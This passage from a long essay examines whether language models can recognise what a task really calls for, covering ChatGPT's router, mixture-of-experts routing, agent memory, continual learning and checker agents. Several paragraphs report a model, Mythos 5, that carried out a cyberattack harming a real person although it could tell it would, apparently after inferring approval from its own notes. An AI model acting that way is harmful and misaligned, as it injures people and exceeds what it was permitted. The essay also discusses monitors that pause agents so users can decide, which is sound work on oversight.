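The success of today's models doesn't refute the theorem either. They do much better than chance at choosing human-like behaviour in scenarios such as the car wash, but the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer, so no finite set of successes can contradict it. For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to predict how complicated a situation must be before a model fails.

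Guerzhoy also offers a more general reason to doubt that human-level language is intractable to produce, because nature has produced it. If producing it is intractable, then either P = NP, contrary to what most computer scientists believe, or people exist because of an exponentially unlikely accident. (P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly.) This argument is suggestive, but evolution took billions of years of trial and error in living creatures, and its success doesn't show that a company could achieve the same by training a transformer on text.

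### What "no free lunch" means

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used against the idea of general intelligence, is another result about learning from arbitrary sources. A small example shows why it is true. Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. A learner sees the answers to the first three questions and has to predict the fourth. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two of the 16 sets agree with them, one ending in yes and the other in no. Averaged over all 16 sets, every learner is therefore right half the time.

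Now suppose the world produces only four of the sets: all yes, all no, and the two that alternate. After yes, no, yes, the fourth answer must be no. A learner that guesses will still be right half the time, but one that expects repetition or alternation will be right every time. Researchers call such an expectation an *inductive bias*. A learner that expected the fourth answer to break the pattern would always be wrong here, but it would be right in a world where that always happened.

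Philosophers reached a related conclusion about the frame problem. Fodor invented the term "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, because none is a fridgeon any more. The assumption that actions leave most things unchanged therefore works only for somebody who already ignores such properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Nelson Goodman's argument that people can generalise from experience only if they start with suitable categories.

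So a learner with no expectations can't recognise frames or anything else. This applies equally to a transformer, a human brain and a system of many separate parts, because each does well on some possible problems only by doing badly on others. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them. Guerzhoy also notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

Recognising frames depends on whether a system's expectations fit the situations it will meet, and those expectations don't come only from its architecture. For example, the versions of Tülu 3 all had the same architecture, but the last stage of training probably taught the model to expect every question to have an answer, which makes it harder to notice that a question is wrong.

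## Is a separate component needed, or is scaling enough?

If training doesn't reliably produce task recognition, engineers could try to build a separate layer that identifies what a request calls for and then passes the request to the component that will carry it out. OpenAI has tried something like this in ChatGPT. Researchers have proposed other additions, including memories, controllers and bodies, but disagree about whether any are necessary.

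### The router in ChatGPT

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was several models of different strength and cost, with a "router" that chose one for each job (Fortune, 2025). Many users assumed it was a single model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model took the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

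The company with a hundred programs needed software like this to replace its employee, but this software does only a small part of the employee's job. OpenAI's designers chose the categories, which were mainly easy and hard. They included no separate category for requests based on a mistake.

Some questions are also hard because they look easy. Whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away looks like a question for the fast model. To detect that it needs more thought, a router would have to work out that the car must be there too, which is the difficult part of the question. A router also has to be fast and use little compute, so it would probably be worse at detecting such questions than the models it chooses between.

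Developers complained that GPT-5 performed worse than its predecessors, and many people blamed the router. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon let users choose "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most to prefer "Auto". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users in December 2025, and for Plus and Pro subscribers the following September. By March 2026, between those two changes, The Decoder was describing it as an option in a settings menu. Most paying users now set the amount of thinking themselves, while ChatGPT Business still has an automatic setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

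This history is only weak evidence about task recognition. OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice", and cost may have mattered too. It had also planned from the start to merge the fast and reasoning models. In August 2026, OpenAI brought them closer together, so that asking for more effort would feel like giving the same model more time. But users again mostly decide how much thought a question should get.

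OpenAI also used the router for safety. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch models for a single message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Days later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reported that the company had trained its fast model to handle signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, and would send those conversations to the fast model instead. Further training had removed the need to switch to a stronger model. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety, but people decided in advance that it should look for distress.

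### Why expert routing is something else

Many large language models contain a different kind of router, as part of a design called *mixture of experts*, a name that suggests a team of specialists. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same large block of calculations in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that block with a set of smaller networks, typically 8 to 128, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only 2 to 15% of them at a time.

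The router gives each expert a score, converts the scores into weights with the same formula that attention uses, and keeps the experts with the highest weights. Here is an example with four experts, where the router keeps two:

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | No |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | No |

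The layer's output is then 0.64 times A's result plus 0.24 times B's. The next layer has its own experts and chooses again.

If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, that would be a kind of task identification. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether experts specialize this way in two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, it identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and it sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 16.6 groups. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so on average an expert handles a mix of loosely related features.

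Training may encourage this. Without intervention, a router tends to send everything to a few experts and leave the others untrained, so developers penalise uneven use. If a batch of training text is mostly medical, sending it all to one medical expert would incur the penalty, so the router learns to spread it across several experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found experts more coherent than Lasy and colleagues did, but the experts specialised in tiny operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The routing does respond to context. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the neurons a model used most in different subjects. In OLMoE, the overlap between subjects was 24%, and it rose only to 48% when the comparison was limited to tokens that all the subjects shared. The model therefore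 often uses different neurons for the same word in different subjects.

Engineers can also make a network choose experts once for a whole text. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites work in which this led experts to specialise by subject, while choosing separately for each token led them towards specialising in shallow grammar. But expert routing can't be the separate component that premise 4 requires, because engineers fix the number of experts before training and the router learns its weights along with the rest of the network. If the router did recognise tasks, it would be an example of a fixed architecture learning to do so.

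### Remembering

The visitor in Savage's kitchen could only save the child from the omelette by remembering the allergy. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't do that, so memory is a plausible missing part. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a definition of learning after release that covers both memory and changes to the network. In symbols,

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the harness has stored outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates them. An agent can learn by changing θ, s or both.

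*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system that changes only s. After each job, the system condenses the feedback into short written lessons, stores them, and retrieves them when they seem relevant to a later job. The baseline agent could already search the roughly 700 policy documents governing its work, so any improvement over it came from remembered experience. The stored lessons also helped other models.

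Memory helps only if an agent retrieves the right item at the right moment, which requires it to identify the task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that learns a rule for fixing one kind of bug. If all its tasks share one memory, the rule may later appear in prompts about quite different bugs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that as a memory grows, irrelevant and outdated items interfere with new work.

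Memory can also preserve a mistaken understanding of a task. Mythos 5 seemed to infer from its own progress notes that somebody had approved its attack. In Futurium's anecdote about the user who made videos, the model had a long record of the user's habits and still misread the request.

A model can also perform well without learning from experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) explains that Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa helped create, separates initial ability from improvement. Researchers run the same series of tasks with and without retained experience, then subtract the second score from the first. A system that goes from 68 to 70 with memory has gained less than one that goes from 35 to 50. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a summary of the paper by An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, reports that simply leaving past work in the model's input beat dedicated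 memory products. This suggests that today's models can already use their experience, and that elaborate memory systems may lose some of it.

### Changing the weights

Many researchers think notes are a poor substitute for learning, because a person who practises gets better without looking anything up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that this kind of learning is difficult for AI models because new training alters the same weights that hold their existing knowledge and can abruptly erase it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain divides learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

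Google Research's Nested Learning borrows the idea of learning at several speeds. Some parts of the network adapt quickly to the current input, others change slowly, and the deepest stay mostly fixed. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that a prototype called Hope beat a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense. Gabe Goodhart of IBM found the results promising but said they do not solve forgetting. Goodhart added that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day.

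Hope is a new architecture, so it is closer to what defenders of premise 4 have in mind than a notebook is. But those results don't measure task recognition. Continual learning could correct a model's bad habits, but it could also strengthen them, because a model that learns from every customer will learn whatever the customers reward. If they reward confident answers, it may become less likely to point out that a question has no answer, as Tülu 3 became in its last stage of training.

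An agent's notes and weights may work best together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) found signs that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve how agents use retained experience. If so, developers can train a model to use its memory better without adding anything to the model.

### A controller that decides how to learn

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, gives the most explicit design for a supervising layer. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that toddlers switch freely between watching others and trying things themselves. Engineers make that choice for AI models in advance, with fixed training recipes.

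The proposed system has three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, System B learns by acting, and System M controls how they are combined with a memory of past episodes. System M monitors only a few summary signals, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and uses them to change how the other parts are connected.

That could help when a wrong frame causes prediction errors, because a robot whose predictions suddenly go wrong has probably assumed something false. But many wrong frames cause no errors at the time. A visitor who cooks a perfect omelette for an allergic child sees everything go as predicted until the child gets ill. To stop the cooking, System M would need a signal that the omelette was the wrong meal, which would still have to be learned.

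Developers might not have to build the controller separately either. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people learn to monitor their own thinking, argues that AI systems should be able to learn this kind of control and make it automatic through practice. It also notes that current systems are often poor at detecting their own errors, which is some reason to try both building a separate controller and training systems to learn this control.

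### A second agent to ask the question

Another way to add a layer is to run more copies of a model. Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able to run several agents at once on different parts of a job. This saves time, but something else must first define each agent's part. Whatever divides the job has to interpret the whole assignment, and if it is the same kind of model, it will probably make the same mistakes in interpreting it.

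Extra agents look more useful as checkers. In AISI's replays of the July cyberattack, once Mythos 5 had a few clues, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. A second agent that paused the work and asked about that harm might have prevented it. Microsoft used a similar idea in diagnosis, where one of five simulated doctors had to challenge the current theory. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, it added a monitor that can pause a conversation when an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions, so that the user can decide what to do.

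A checker can use the same network as the agent it checks, so it needs no new architecture, but it does need a well-chosen question. GPT-5.4 was much worse at grading answers to the CORE-100 scenarios when researchers told it which constraint to look for. A checker asked only about dangers its designers foresaw is limited to those categories, as ChatGPT's router is.

### World models and bodies

LeCun has long argued that language models lack a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of video. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a scene, which is easier than predicting every pixel. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object, in laboratories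 that were not in its training data.

A good world model would help with the car wash, since it would predict that a car left at home stays dirty. But a system can predict accurately without recognizing which predictions matter. Dennett's second robot was still correctly working out consequences when the bomb exploded. Ordinary transformers also form some internal models, such as the map in the taxi network, but fail to use them properly.

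Jaeger and colleagues would say that a system with any of these components still has nothing at stake, so none of its predictions matter to the system itself. Few people have turned this view into a design. *Relevance Realization as a Solution to the Frame Problem*, a thesis at Utrecht University, rated four proposed architectures for general AI by how many features of relevance realization they include. AKIRA and IKON FLUX scored highest. The ratings measure how well each design fits the theory, so they can't show whether the theory is right.

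Robotics provides an argument that a body alone isn't enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. The robots' bodies are therefore already good enough for that work, but they lack a learner as capable as a person. Someone like Jaeger could reply that the person at the controls has a living body, so the observation doesn't show that a learner could do without one.

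### What produced the gains of 2026?

Newer models infer goals and challenge nonsense much better than those of 2025, but outsiders can measure only some of the causes. Anybody with access to a model can test the effect of a harness by running the model in two different ones, which is how we know that keeping Astra's earlier reasoning greatly raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. Testing what went into the model itself requires training a second copy with one thing changed, which only the company that built it can do.

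Companies have published little that would help show whether scaling is enough. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the architectures of GPT-5's models, its router or the whole system, or the training methods and data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much size, data, reinforcement learning and design each contributed to the 2026 gains. It would help if they released copies of a model from each stage of training, as the developers of Tülu 3 did, along with smaller versions trained on the same data.

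Training for specific behaviours has probably contributed. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI presumably trains its models to follow this guidance. They may therefore get better at challenging questions through deliberate training, without any increase in size.

Extra practice of this kind counts as scaling in premise 4's sense, as it did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the effort companies put into building practice environments and collecting expert demonstrations. Patel thinks that if people have to prepare practice for each skill, models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need. Roitblat would count this preparation as part of the "anthropogenic debt". The disagreement would matter less if developers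 could show that practice in some kinds of office work makes a model better at spotting mistaken assignments in kinds for which nobody had prepared practice.

### Who expects scaling to be enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As late as July, *Learning on the Job* still described agents as built on models whose weights are fixed at release.

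Memory might make that unimportant. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are steadily improving at writing notes and finding information in long inputs, and that companies already train them to summarise their work for later use. Models would then gain a mundane form of continual learning without a theoretical breakthrough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for changing the weights may also be closer than most people assume.

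Other researchers expect that AI will need a new way of learning. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say but have no goal in the world and no way to learn from what happens to them. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, even though supporters of scaling often quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argues for general methods that make use of growing computing power, and language models may not be the best of those.

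Chollet proposes a different remedy, which is to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. He co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to do this. A correct program works on new cases however much they differ from the examples, so it would be useful in unfamiliar situations. Astra's performance on Chollet's own games makes it harder to argue that a commercial model can't handle such situations, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra uses a similar method.

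Most of these people have money or a reputation at stake, so their reasons are more useful than their confidence. Amodei sells current models, while Sutskever and Chollet run companies that are looking for something else. A new learning method would be convenient but not essential if models can learn well enough from their inputs and notes. But if some lessons can only be learned by changing the weights, better notes will eventually stop helping. Continual Learning Bench slightly favours the view that inputs and notes are enough, but it only compares memory systems built around frozen models, so it provides little evidence about models whose weights change as they work.

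In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that specifying tasks and overseeing AI will become a larger part of people's jobs. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what they want.

Epoch AI's trials fit this prediction, since models did best at clearly defined work and somebody still had to choose which chart to make. But the division of work between people and models is changing. A model that infers goals well needs less specification, so people who now write detailed instructions may write shorter ones. People might still have to do some of that work even if models become excellent at recognising tasks. If a family disagrees about whether to spend its savings on a bigger kitchen, a model could point out that they are arguing about the wrong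 thing, but they would still have to decide what they want.
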